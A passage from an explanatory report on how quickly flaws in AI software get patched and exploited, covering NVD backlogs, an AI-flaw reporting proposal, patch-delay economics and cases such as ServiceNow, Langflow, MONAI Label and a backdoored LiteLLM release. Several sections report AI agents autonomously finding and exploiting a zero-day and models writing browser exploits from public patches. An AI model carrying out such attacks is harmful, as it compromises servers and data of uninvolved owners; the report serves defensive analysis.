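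NIST attributes the change to the volume of CVE submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The NVD analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities then more than doubled in 2026.

The effect on AI software depends on which products qualify. A widely used inference server could meet the second or third condition, but a new agent framework might not qualify until attackers had already used the flaw. VulnCheck first saw attacks on the Flowise flaw 196 days after its CVE record appeared. Today, the record for a similar flaw in a similar product could wait that long for analysis.

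A scanner that relies on NVD's product lists might then miss the flaw. Scanners that use OSV or GitHub's advisories can still match it by package name, so the change affects open-source Python packages less than software that has no such listing. The loss of a second severity score matters for both kinds of software, because a company that scores its own product has an interest in a low number. NVD's *CVE-2026-6875 Detail* (2026) shows that ServiceNow scored that flaw at 9.5, so it doesn't seem to have understated the severity in that case.

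### A proposal for reporting AI flaws

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued that general-purpose AI needs its own reporting system. They use "flaw" more broadly than the CVE Program uses "vulnerability", so that it includes harmful or unreliable behaviour as well as security problems. They make three proposals:

- Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and submit reports in a standard form, so that providers could reproduce and sort them.
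- Providers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, a promise known as a safe harbour.
- A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it might affect, including other model developers and the companies that build on their models.

The third addresses a problem that the CVE system handles badly. A jailbreak written for one company's model often works on others, but a report to one provider doesn't reach the rest. CERT/CC coordinated across companies in April 2025, when it published a warning about two jailbreaks that worked on AI services from several of them.

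One objection is that providers would receive too many reports. Almost anyone can get a bad answer from a chatbot, and maintainers already struggle with bulk reports of ordinary software flaws. A standard form would make reports quicker to process but also easier to submit. The coordinating body would therefore need staff to reject weak reports and combine duplicates.

Sharing a jailbreak with dozens of companies before publishing it would help them prepare, but any of them could leak it. With ordinary software, the finder can keep the details of a flaw private until a fix is ready. A jailbreak may never have a complete fix, so the body would have to choose between keeping it secret indefinitely and publishing it while it still works.

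The safe harbour is hard to apply, as ServiceNow's June case shows. The company accepted that researchers had caused the activity, but Cory Michal of the security firm AppOmni told SC Media that at least one system involved also seemed to have targeted customers of other online services. A provider can't easily tell research from theft using its logs. Rules of conduct would help. For example, if researchers had to test only on their own accounts, anyone who read a stranger's data would lose the protection.

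These objections are good reasons to start with a narrower system for flaws that expose data, let an outsider control a tool, or affect several providers' models, but they don't justify leaving model flaws without a shared reporting route. The proposal would do less to shorten the final step of the lag, because a company that receives a report about a model's behaviour may have no fix to install.

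### Do the people responsible know?

A published warning also has to reach someone who understands it. Kula, German and colleagues examined more than 4,600 GitHub projects for *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (2018) and found that 81.5% still had outdated dependencies. They also surveyed developers whose projects used vulnerable dependencies, and 69% said they had not known about the vulnerabilities. Many saw updates as extra work. The study covers software in general, and automatic alerts have become much more common since then, so the share of developers who are unaware may now be lower.

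Studies of machine-learning practitioners have mostly focused on a different danger, adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker manipulates a model through its inputs or training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

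Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*. They found that employers gave the interviewees little motivation or training to deal with attacks on AI systems, and rewarded other goals. The interviewees also found it hard to judge how much risk their own systems faced. More information would solve only part of this, because an engineer who learns of an attack but has no time set aside for security may do nothing differently.

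A larger successor, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their systems with the attacks that academics study. Every type of attack was relevant to some real system, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would have in practice. Practitioners may therefore have good reason to ignore some academic warnings, but they risk dismissing a report of remote code execution in their inference server as theoretical too.

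None of these studies asked the operators of AI servers whether they had heard of a particular CVE, how they heard about it, and what they did next. Most of the interviews also took place before companies widely adopted agents that can run commands. The studies make it plausible that responsibility for security is unclear in many machine-learning teams, but they can't show how many missed updates result from ignorance and how many from a deliberate decision to wait.

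### Why an informed owner may still wait

Owners of AI systems have several practical reasons to delay an update, the simplest of which is reproducibility. A research team that wants to repeat last year's experiment needs the same software, because a new version of a library can change the order of calculations and slightly alter the results. The team therefore pins every version, which also keeps the old flaws in place.

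The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models add another constraint. A security fix may exist only in the newest inference server, which may require a particular PyTorch version. That version may need a newer release of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the new CUDA may need a newer driver. CUDA 13, for example, requires driver version 580 or later. On a shared cluster, the person who wants the fix often can't change the driver, and the administrator who can has to consider everyone else's programs. CUDA 13 also dropped support for some older GPUs, including the V100 from 2017, so their owners might have to replace them or apply the fix to old code by hand.

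Owners also have to check that the update hasn't broken anything, which programmers call regression testing. Many tests of ordinary code either pass or fail, but a model's answers can vary from run to run, so its owner has to compare how often each version answers correctly. If a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 88% requires about 3,800 questions per version, assuming a conventional significance test and separate questions for each version. Using the same questions for both usually reduces the number, but someone still has to write them, pay for the computing time and judge the answers.

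Sometimes nobody is available to do this work. Research code may outlast the grant that paid for it, and the person who wrote it may have left. Companies copy the code because it works, without employing anyone who could repair it. An owner with no inventory of its systems may forget that a test server from last year is still running, and so never consider whether to update it.

### The cost of waiting

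The owner's decision can be expressed as a comparison of two expected costs. Let d be the number of days the owner tests before installing, q(d) the chance that the update still causes an outage after d days of testing, and C the cost of that outage. Let λ (lambda) be the daily chance of a successful attack while the flaw remains, and L the owner's loss from such an attack. If λ is small, the expected cost is approximately:

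cost(d) = q(d) × C + λ × d × L

The risk that a patch will break a system falls as testing finds more problems, but the risk of an attack on the unpatched system grows every day. The best delay before installing the patch is the one that minimizes the sum of these risks.

In this invented example, a company runs an AI service for its customers. A broken update would cost the company $40,000. The chance of one is 20% without testing, and each week of testing halves it. A break-in would cost the company $500,000, and the daily chance of one is 0.05%, so each day it waits to update costs it $250 on average. A break-in would also cost its customers $1 million, which the company would never have to repay.

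| Days of testing | Expected cost of a broken update | Company's expected loss from attack | Company's total | Total including customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 7 | $4,000 | $1,750 | $5,750 | $9,250 |
| 14 | $2,000 | $3,500 | $5,500 | $12,500 |
| 21 | $1,000 | $5,250 | $6,250 | $16,750 |
| 28 | $500 | $7,000 | $7,500 | $21,500 |

Of these options, the company does best by testing for two weeks. If it had to count its customers' losses too, it would do best to install at once. Because it pays the whole cost of a broken update but only a third of the cost of an attack, even a careful company will wait longer than is best for itself and its customers combined. Economists call the customers' share an externality, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision.

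The people harmed may not be customers. In the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign, attackers used compromised Ray clusters to break into others, so an owner who left a cluster open increased the risk for other Ray users. Contracts and liability laws can make the owner pay for some of the harm, but only if the victim can show where the attack came from.

The best delay changes quickly with λ. If someone publishes a working attack and the daily chance rises to 0.2%, each day of delay costs the company $1,000, and installing immediately becomes its cheapest option too. If the server is on an isolated network and the chance is only 0.005%, waiting four weeks costs $1,200, compared with $8,000 for installing the update untested. A rule that every owner must install every update immediately would therefore waste money on some systems.

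Real owners don't know λ, and the model assumes they spend the delay testing. An owner who just postpones the update runs the same risk of attack but learns about problems with it only if other users report them. The two kinds of failure also feel different to the person deciding. If an update causes an outage, colleagues notice within hours and know who installed it. An attack may never come, and if it does, it may be hard to trace to one postponed update.

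Installing a fix doesn't always remove the risk. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to fully remove the vulnerability. This slightly reduces the benefit of updating early but is a weak reason to wait, since most of the fixes worked.

### Hosted and self-hosted repair at ServiceNow

ServiceNow runs its AI Platform on its own servers for some customers, while others run it themselves. CVE-2026-6875 affected both groups, so repairs on ServiceNow's servers can be compared with repairs on systems that customers run. The flaw was in a sandbox for scripts, not in an AI model. It let someone without an account run code on the platform and, through it, on connected servers that are often inside a company's network.

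| Date in 2026 | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 0 | Searchlight Cyber reports the flaw |
| By 2 April | 1 | ServiceNow protects the instances it hosts |
| 22 April | 21 | ServiceNow reserves the CVE identifier |
| June or mid-July | 61 to 104 | Self-hosted customers can get the patched releases |
| 13 July | 103 | ServiceNow publishes the CVE record and an advisory |
| 14 July | 104 | Searchlight Cyber publishes a working attack |
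| 17 July | 107 | The threat intelligence firm Defused sees the first attempts to use it |

Searchlight Cyber, which found the vulnerability, says in *Smashing the ServiceNow Sandbox* (2026) that ServiceNow protected all cloud instances within 24 hours. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow pre-auth RCE exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-6875)* (2026) also dates the update to the day after the vulnerability was reported. ServiceNow's own description, which NVD reproduces, confirms that the company updated hosted instances but gives no date.

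That first change was also only a partial repair. It stopped outsiders from altering certain built-in functions that the attack depended on. According to Searchlight Cyber, patches for the underlying problems followed over the next few weeks. The one-day figure therefore measures how long ServiceNow took to block the known attack on its own servers, and T(fix) came later.

Sources disagree about when self-hosted customers could get the fix. The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026) reports that ServiceNow released patches throughout June. SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release* dates the release to 13 July, and Help Net Security puts it in the same week. ServiceNow published its advisory on 13 July, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)*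 (2026), so some reporters may have mistaken the announcement date for the release date.

If the June dates are right, customers who routinely installed new releases could have been safe two to six weeks before the public heard of the flaw. Others may not have known that those releases were urgent. If the fix instead came out on 13 July, even the most careful self-hosted customers had only four days to install it before the first reported exploitation attempts.

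#### Was the flaw really exploited?

The evidence of attacks comes from Defused alone. Defused first reported that attackers had escaped the sandbox by a different method from the published one. John Strand, Denis Calderone and other specialists commented for SC Media before Defused corrected that report, and Calderone warned that blocking the published technique would not be enough. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure* explains that the attack Defused had captured was identical to Searchlight Cyber's demonstration.

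SecurityWeek found no other reports of exploitation and said the activity might have been security professionals looking for vulnerable systems. ServiceNow said it had seen no evidence linking the activity to instances it hosts, but that statement does not cover customers' own servers. Defused's report shows that somebody used the attack by 17 July, but not that anyone broke into a company. Calderone's advice to install the patch was still sound, because blocking one technique does not fix the flaw.

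#### Why hosting was faster

ServiceNow controls the hosted platform, so it could protect every customer there with one change. For self-hosted customers, it had to produce patches for several release lines, and then each customer had to install one. Strand told SC Media that companies also put fewer engineers on self-hosted products and have to test each fix against many different installations. He said many self-hosted systems take weeks to repair fully. He was speaking from general experience, and nobody has published how many ServiceNow customers had installed the patch by 17 July.

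Those customers had a reason to test the patch before installing it. It added a restriction, Guarded Script, which allows only a single simple expression inside the sandbox and rejects loops, assignments and variable declarations. This makes another escape much less likely, but it could break customers' scripts that use those features.

Calderone defended the three months of silence as time well spent on a difficult repair. That defense is convincing for hosted customers, who were already protected. Self-hosted customers without a patch were relying on nobody else finding the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others independently find about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At a constant rate, the chance over 103 days would be only about 1.6%. But the estimate predates AI systems that search for vulnerabilities, so the risk in 2026 may have been higher.

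When software is hosted, the provider decides when to fix it, and that can take weeks. ServiceNow closed the flaw in its hosted platform in June, 44 days after the first submission. A self-hosted customer who learned of such a flaw could have blocked the address or disconnected the server, but hosted customers had to wait for ServiceNow, and most of them didn't know about the flaw.

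## How quickly do attackers use the gap?

Attackers have tried to use flaws in AI software within a day of disclosure. In one case in 2026, they broke into a server more than two months before the flaw became public. For software in general, known attacks typically come a few days after disclosure, and that delay has barely changed since 2022.

### Scans, attempted attacks and compromises

News reports often describe a flaw as "exploited" without making clear which of these events happened:

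| Event | What an outsider does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Checks whether a server runs certain software or a vulnerable version | Someone is looking for targets |
| Attempted attack | Sends a request that uses the flaw | Someone has worked out how to use it |
| Compromise | Gains control of a real system or takes its data | At least one owner has suffered harm |

Much of the evidence on timing comes from honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attacks. An attack on a honeypot can succeed without harming anyone, so it is evidence that someone attempted an attack but not that they compromised a real system.

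### Langflow: 20 hours

Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks on running systems, recorded the first attempted attack on its honeypots just under 20 hours after the advisory for Langflow's code-execution flaw came out (*CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and the attempt came at 16:04 UTC the next day.

That first request ran a harmless command and sent the result to an outside server, confirming to the sender that the attack worked. The same test came from three other internet addresses. Attackers using their own scripts then looked through the decoys' files and tried to install more software. At 20:55, almost 25 hours after the advisory, one of them began copying a decoy's settings, which on a real Langflow server often include database passwords and keys for cloud services.

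Sysdig recorded six addresses in 48 hours but suspects that a single operator controlled the four that sent the same test. The other two sent data to the same server, so the six addresses may belong to only two attackers. Sysdig wrote in its headline that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines", but the attacks it documents were on decoys, and it names no owner of a real system who lost data. Sysdig set up the decoys within hours of the advisory and would have missed any earlier attack.

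Nobody had published a working attack at that point, but the advisory named the vulnerable address and explained how code could reach it. Srivastava, who found the flaw, told The Hacker News that a single web request was enough. When The Hacker News reported the attacks, the fix was in a development version, 1.9.0.dev8, so owners who install only finished releases could not yet patch, though they could block access to the vulnerable address.

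### PraisonAI: under four hours, or about three days

PraisonAI, a framework for running several AI agents together, included an old server program with authentication switched off. One address on this server listed the owner's agents, and another started whatever job the owner had prepared for them.

GitHub published the advisory for CVE-2026-44338 on 11 May 2026 at 13:56:16 UTC. Sysdig's sensors recorded a program calling itself "CVE-Detector/1.0" requesting the list of agents at 17:40:55, 3 hours, 44 minutes and 39 seconds later (Clark, 2026).

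This request was somewhere between a scan and an attempted attack. It used the flaw to ask for information without a token, apparently only to check whether the server was vulnerable. The program never tried to start a job. Clark thinks its operator was making a list of targets for other tools to attack later.

The time of disclosure is also uncertain. *PraisonAI*, an entry in the database of the security firm Pentest-Tools, dates the CVE record to 8 May. If the details were public then, the scanner arrived about three days after disclosure. Flowise's advisory and CVE record also had different dates, and a difference of a few days matters much more when the interval is measured in hours.

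The Hacker News (2026) lists version 4.6.34 as the fix. According to Clark, 4.6.33 was still the newest release when GitHub published the advisory, so every up-to-date installation of the old server was vulnerable.

The case shows that a project doesn't have to be famous to attract scanners. PraisonAI had about 7,100 GitHub stars, compared with 145,000 for Langflow. Clark argues that exploitation within hours is becoming normal, citing similar cases at Langflow, LMDeploy and Marimo. But he doesn't report how many other AI flaws Sysdig was watching for, or how many of them attracted no attention. He also links the trend to attackers' use of AI, without evidence that AI helped anyone build this scanner.

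### What the records show across all software

Lbath and colleagues avoid relying on selected cases by using public records for all kinds of software. They date each attack to the day CISA added the flaw to its known exploited vulnerabilities catalogue. They also cite results from VulnCheck and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The Hacker News cites another security firm, Rapid7.

| Source | Measure | Result |
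|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record to CISA listing, median for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Share of listings on or before the day of the CVE record | 24% to 30% a year, with no trend |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record to first public exploit code, median | 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025; 5 days in 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch to first observed attack, mean | 63 days in 2018 and 2019; 5 days in 2023; an estimated −7 days in 2025 |
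| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of disclosure | Flat |
| Rapid7 | Publication to CISA listing, median | Fell from 8.5 days to 5 over a year |

Exploit code is a program or set of instructions that carries out an attack. Attackers don't have to publish the exploit code they use, so they may not have slowed down in 2026 even though public exploit code appeared more slowly. The first people to attack Langflow already had private exploit code.

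CISA usually lists a flaw after the first attack, since the agency waits for reliable evidence. Sysdig recorded attempts on the Langflow flaw within a day of the advisory, but CISA didn't add it until 25 March, eight days after the advisory. For flaws that attackers use, the true delay before the first attack is therefore probably shorter than the 2 to 5 days in the table. The median leaves out flaws that CISA never lists, so it doesn't describe how soon an ordinary new flaw will be attacked.

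Even without any acceleration, attackers usually start well within the 43-day median that Verizon found for complete removal.

### Why the averages disagree

Mandiant's mean of −7 days and the steady medians can both be right. Mandiant counts days from the patch, so an attack that began long before it contributes a large negative number, which can lower a mean much more than a median.

Suppose attackers use ten flaws, and each flaw's fix comes out on the day of disclosure. They attack nine of the flaws three days after the fix and the tenth 97 days before it:

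- The mean is (9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7 days.
- The median is 3 days.
- The share attacked by the day of disclosure is 10%.

If the early attack had begun 197 days before the fix, the mean would fall to −17 days, but the median and the share would stay the same. A mean of −7 days may therefore reflect a few long-running secret attacks, and doesn't imply that attackers usually have a week's head start.

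VulnCheck's flat share has the opposite weakness. It can reveal an increase in attacks on or before the day of disclosure, but not whether later attacks are starting sooner. For example, the share would not change if attackers who used to start 20 days after disclosure now started after 2.

Lbath and colleagues include only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, which gives each year's flaws the same amount of time to be attacked. Without such a limit, attackers tend to look slower to exploit older flaws, because a flaw disclosed in 2018 could have been first attacked years later, while a recent flaw can only have been attacked early or not yet.

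This may help explain a much more dramatic figure that Sysdig quotes from the Zero Day Clock, which tracks more than 83,000 CVEs. The project's median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. If it groups flaws by year of disclosure, a flaw disclosed in July 2024 was only about 630 days old when Sysdig quoted the figure, so its recorded delay could not have been as long as 771 days.

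Sysdig also quotes the project's finding that 80% of public exploits appeared before the official advisory. Lbath and colleagues found that the median exploit appeared a day or two after the CVE record. Both findings could be true of the same flaws only if many CVE records came out before the advisories. More likely, the two projects count different exploits or use different dates.

The 90-day limit excludes slow cases such as Flowise, and this could make faster attacks look slower. If attackers began to use some flaws after two months instead of six, those flaws would enter the data for the first time and could raise the median.

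Rapid7 uses the same catalogue but reports a fall from 8.5 days to 5. The discrepancy could come from a different time limit or a different way of assigning flaws to years, but The Hacker News doesn't give enough detail to tell.

### Exploits that AI systems build from public fixes

A public fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, but turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take skills that few people had, especially for complex programs such as browsers.

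AI systems can now do much of this work. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners, used public patches to write attacks on browser engines within hours. In another, GLM 5.3 developed attacks against six releases of the Firefox browser, using only information public when each release came out. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so its developer can't revoke access for people who misuse it.

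Records of real attacks don't yet show a matching change. The most obvious explanation is that attackers rarely use these systems, or use them in ways that CISA's catalogue doesn't capture. Defenders may also be keeping up. Lbath and colleagues say the records aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

Lbath and colleagues used CVE records only up to mid-July 2026, to allow enough time for attacks to appear. GLM 5.3 came out in August, so their results don't cover the period after a model of that ability became available to everyone.

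Attackers use AI agents. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which criminals used several agent programs to compromise at least 27 companies and steal more than 600,000 payment card records. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that the company's decoys received requests from agents running on another attack framework, ARTEX, in October and November 2026. But Lbath and colleagues say no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to such agents.

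AI may also make less difference for the flaws in AI software that attackers have exploited fastest. Attackers could exploit Langflow's flaw with one request, and PraisonAI's with a request that needed no password. A person who had read either advisory could write the attack quickly without AI.

### MONAI Label: an attack before any fix

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train AI models on them. In September 2026, AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in it and used the flaw to take control of a university's server. This was a zero-day attack, meaning it happened before the developers had a fix.

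The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for automated security testing. Amazon's threat researchers learned of the campaign because the attackers had left their control panel online without a password. The operator had given the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain command-line access. Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence, but not to a known group or to the government, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

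The flaw was that the function for storing uploaded files did not check that they would stay inside the intended folder. Authentication was off by default, as it had been in Ray, so anyone who could reach the server could write files elsewhere on the machine.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 September | The campaign takes place, and Amazon finds the attackers' control panel |
| 19 October | The maintainers add a fix to the public source code |
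| 18 November | The maintainers publish an advisory |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its account of the attack |
| 22 November | The maintainers release the fixed version, 0.8.6 |

The previous release, 0.8.5, dated from 2024. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) gives the date of the new release. An owner who installed the new release within a minute would have had almost no patching delay, but would still have been vulnerable for more than ten weeks after the attack. Reports published on 21 and 22 November correctly said there was no fixed version to install.

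For 34 days, the fix was in the source code but not in a release. A skilled owner could have applied it by hand if they had known it mattered. The advisory came out 30 days after the change became public, so attackers watching the project's code could have started studying the flaw before owners who waited for a warning knew about it. No source reports that any attacker did this.

The agents took 11 minutes to go from mapping the MONAI Label server's functions to writing files on it, which is very fast for finding and using an unknown flaw. Headlines focused on that figure, but the whole attack took longer. The agents had already spent about 16 hours failing to break into a database at one university, and had tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords elsewhere. They took full control of the server in a later session.

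Unlike the events at Sysdig's decoys, this was a compromise, but its confirmed extent is small. Amazon believes, but hasn't confirmed, that the attacker used the same flaw at a second university. Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026) notes that Amazon reported no theft of scans or patient data.

Faster patching also can't undo a compromise. An attacker who has taken control of a server may have copied its passwords or installed another way in, and updating to version 0.8.6 fixes neither problem. According to Mynavi News, the maintainers therefore tell owners whose servers were reachable from untrusted networks to check for suspicious file changes before putting the servers back into service.

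### Is AI software attacked faster than other software?

There is no good evidence that attackers exploit flaws in AI software faster than flaws in other software. The fastest cases in AI software have close equivalents in other software. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, saw attacks using React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used library for building websites, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. Moses reports an attempt to use PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, four days before its disclosure in October 2026. AI software also has slow cases, including Flowise.

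The aggregate records don't separate AI software from other software, and the individual cases come mostly from security companies, which have little reason to write about a flaw that nobody attacked. Langflow and PraisonAI were also easy targets because attackers didn't need an account to exploit them. An equally simple flaw in an ordinary web server might have attracted attackers just as quickly.

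Sysdig suggests that AI servers might be unusually attractive to attackers because they often hold keys to paid AI services and company databases, and because data science teams may update them less regularly than other systems. Both reasons are plausible. They would make an attack more profitable or more likely to succeed, but wouldn't necessarily make it start sooner.

To compare how quickly attackers exploit flaws in AI and ordinary software, researchers would need to run decoys of both before the flaws are disclosed, match the flaws by severity and ease of attack, and count both attacked and unattacked flaws.

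## Which measures shorten the lag?

The best-tested ways to shorten the lag are automatic updates, which reduce the patching delay, and bots that propose dependency updates, which reduce the adoption delay. Both can deliver a malicious release if an attacker publishes one. Other measures act earlier, by preventing flaws or speeding up repairs.

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed measures. They rated evidence strong if the measure improved security in everyday use, someone confirmed the result, and the data didn't come only from a company selling the measure. They rated any other measured result on real software moderate, unless it came only from such a company, and all remaining evidence weak. The table matches some of their grades to the delays defined earlier.

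| Measure | What it shortens or prevents | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Repeated memory flaws | Strong |
| AI searches by the owners of the code | Undisclosed period | Moderate |
| AI-written patches that a person reviews | Repair time | Moderate |
| Proof required with each report | Repair time | Weak |
| Automated dependency updates | Adoption delay | Moderate |
| Automatic updates | Patching delay | Moderate |
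| Dividing a program into isolated parts | Damage while a flaw is open, not the lag itself | Moderate |

Memory-safe languages such as Rust stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory reserved for it. On Android, memory flaws fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. AI software would probably benefit less, because most inference servers and agent frameworks are written largely in Python, which is already memory-safe. Their recurring flaws tend to involve pickle, exec() or missing authentication. Safer defaults, such as PyTorch's restricted loading, and searches for variants of known flaws address these problems more directly, but the evidence for them is limited to individual cases and small tests.

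### Automatic updates

Lbath and colleagues report that silent updates, which install without asking the user, patched half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Their numbers come from *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues. It used data from Symantec's security software to follow ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox and Adobe Reader, over the five years ending in 2012.

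The 8.4 million machines are all the machines in the study, and they did not all share one flaw. Nappa and colleagues sorted 1,593 vulnerabilities into 408 groups, each fixed by a single release, and estimated how long half of the vulnerable machines took to get each fix. For both silent and manual updates, only 78% of the groups reached that point before observation ended, so the medians of 27 and 41 days probably leave out the slowest cases. The study also reports a median of 45 days for all users. An overall median can't be higher than the medians of both its parts, so the 27- and 41-day figures must cover only some of the cases.

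If owners patched at a constant rate, the share of machines still vulnerable after t days would be:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h is the half-life. After 90 days, 0.5^(90/27) gives about 10% for silent updates, and 0.5^(90/41) gives about 22% for manual ones.

The real shares were probably higher, because patching slows down over time. Chrome updated automatically throughout the study, and half of the vulnerable copies had the fix within 15 days. If the same fraction of the remaining copies had been patched each day, 90% would have had the fix after about 50 days, but it took 246 days.

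One reason is that Nappa and colleagues counted copies that people had installed but rarely opened. An earlier study that counted only active copies of Chrome found that 97% were on the new version within 21 days. Old AI servers may be a bigger problem than unopened browsers, because a forgotten test server keeps accepting requests while it runs.

Turning automatic updates on by default makes a large difference. Nappa and colleagues cite research on Windows Update in which 90% of users had every earlier patch, compared with fewer than 5% before Microsoft made automatic updates the default. But even fast updates can arrive after an exploit does. For 54 vulnerabilities with a recorded exploit, the median share of machines patched by the time the exploit appeared was at most 14%.

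None of this research covered AI servers, where an update may need a new graphics driver or change a model's answers. A staged rollout is a reasonable compromise. The owner installs the update on a few servers, compares their errors and answers with those of the rest, and then either updates the remaining servers or restores the old version. A bad update then affects only those few servers, which lowers C, the cost of an outage in the earlier formula, so the owner can test for fewer days. Someone with a single server can't do this, but can keep the old version ready to restore.

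### Dependency bots

A dependency bot proposes changes to a project's list of dependencies. The best known is Dependabot, which GitHub provides free of charge. It handles a security fix as follows:

1. It compares the project's dependencies with published advisories.
2. If a dependency has a known flaw, it opens a pull request that changes the version to a fixed one.
3. The project's automated tests run on the change, if there are any.
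4. A maintainer reads the request and merges or closes it.

GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests* recommends having automated tests in place before merging. Lbath and colleagues report that projects accepted 65% of these security updates and that 3% broke the build (the process that turns source code into a working program), though the 3% figure is misleading.

In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021), Alfadel, Costa and colleagues studied 15,243 security pull requests that Dependabot sent to 2,904 JavaScript projects between June 2017 and April 2020. They found that maintainers had merged 65.4% of the 13,003 requests that were no longer open, typically within a day. If the 2,240 open requests count as not merged, the share falls to 56%.

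Alfadel and colleagues found that failed tests explained 3.2% of the pull requests closed without a merge, or about 1% of all the requests that maintainers or Dependabot had merged or closed. Neither figure is the chance that an update will break a program, because both exclude merged updates that caused trouble later.

Few of the closed requests were real refusals. Dependabot had replaced 50.8% with newer requests, developers had already made the change themselves in 30.1%, and 6.6% were for a dependency the project no longer used.

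This is good evidence that maintainers will accept a fix when someone prepares it for them. But all the projects had signed up for Dependabot, and there was no comparison group without it. Merging a request also changes only the project's code, so users still have to install the next release. Because the bot relies on advisories, it doesn't warn about a bundled library that only a detailed SBOM would reveal.

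Bots also act late because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, they check a repository on a schedule, after a developer has uploaded the change. The project runs on the old version until someone merges the correction. YUL, their check for coding agents, avoids this delay by blocking old versions before the agent saves them.

### When the newest release is malicious

Tools that always install the newest release rely on that release being safe. For a short time in March 2026, the newest release of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface, was not safe.

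LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names two compromised releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which appeared on PyPI, Python's public package index, on 24 March. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) reports that they contained code to steal credentials and install a backdoor. Programs that use LiteLLM often hold paid keys for several AI services, so the credentials were valuable. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its build process.

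Sources disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them about 40 minutes after the first appeared at 10:39 UTC, and *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), says the same. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the block at 13:38, almost three hours after the first release.

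The longer time is more plausible. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, and Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48. LiteLLM's account would mean that PyPI blocked the releases at about 11:19, half an hour before the discovery.

Anyone whose installer fetched the newest version during that time could have received the malicious code. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. Pinning often prolongs the lag, but here it kept out a harmful release. A tool such as YUL would have prompted an agent to replace a safe older version with the compromised one.

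Anyone who ran one of these versions has to remove it, replace every password and key that the machine could read, and look for the backdoor.

### Waiting, except for security fixes

One answer is a waiting period, or cooldown, during which an update tool ignores any release younger than a set number of days. A one-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM releases. But waiting also delays genuine fixes, and attackers tried to use the Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its advisory.

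The tool can therefore skip the waiting period and propose the fixed release if an advisory lists the installed version as vulnerable. Dependabot, for example, applies its waiting period to routine updates but not to security updates. The table compares the policies for an owner who installs every update the tool offers.

| Situation | Install at once | Wait 7 days | Wait 7 days, except for security fixes |
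|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious release removed within a day (LiteLLM) | Compromised | Safe | Safe |
| Fix released together with its advisory | Patched on day 0 | Open to attack for 7 days | Patched on day 0 |
| Fix released 79 days before its advisory (PyTorch 2.6) | Patched 79 days before disclosure | Patched 72 days before | Patched 72 days before |
| Malicious release that nobody notices for a month | Compromised | Compromised | Compromised |

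An attacker who has taken over a project's accounts could exploit the exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. The exception is safer if it requires an advisory that someone outside the project has reviewed, and if the tool chooses the lowest fixed version rather than the newest. Dependabot already makes the smallest update that removes the flaw.

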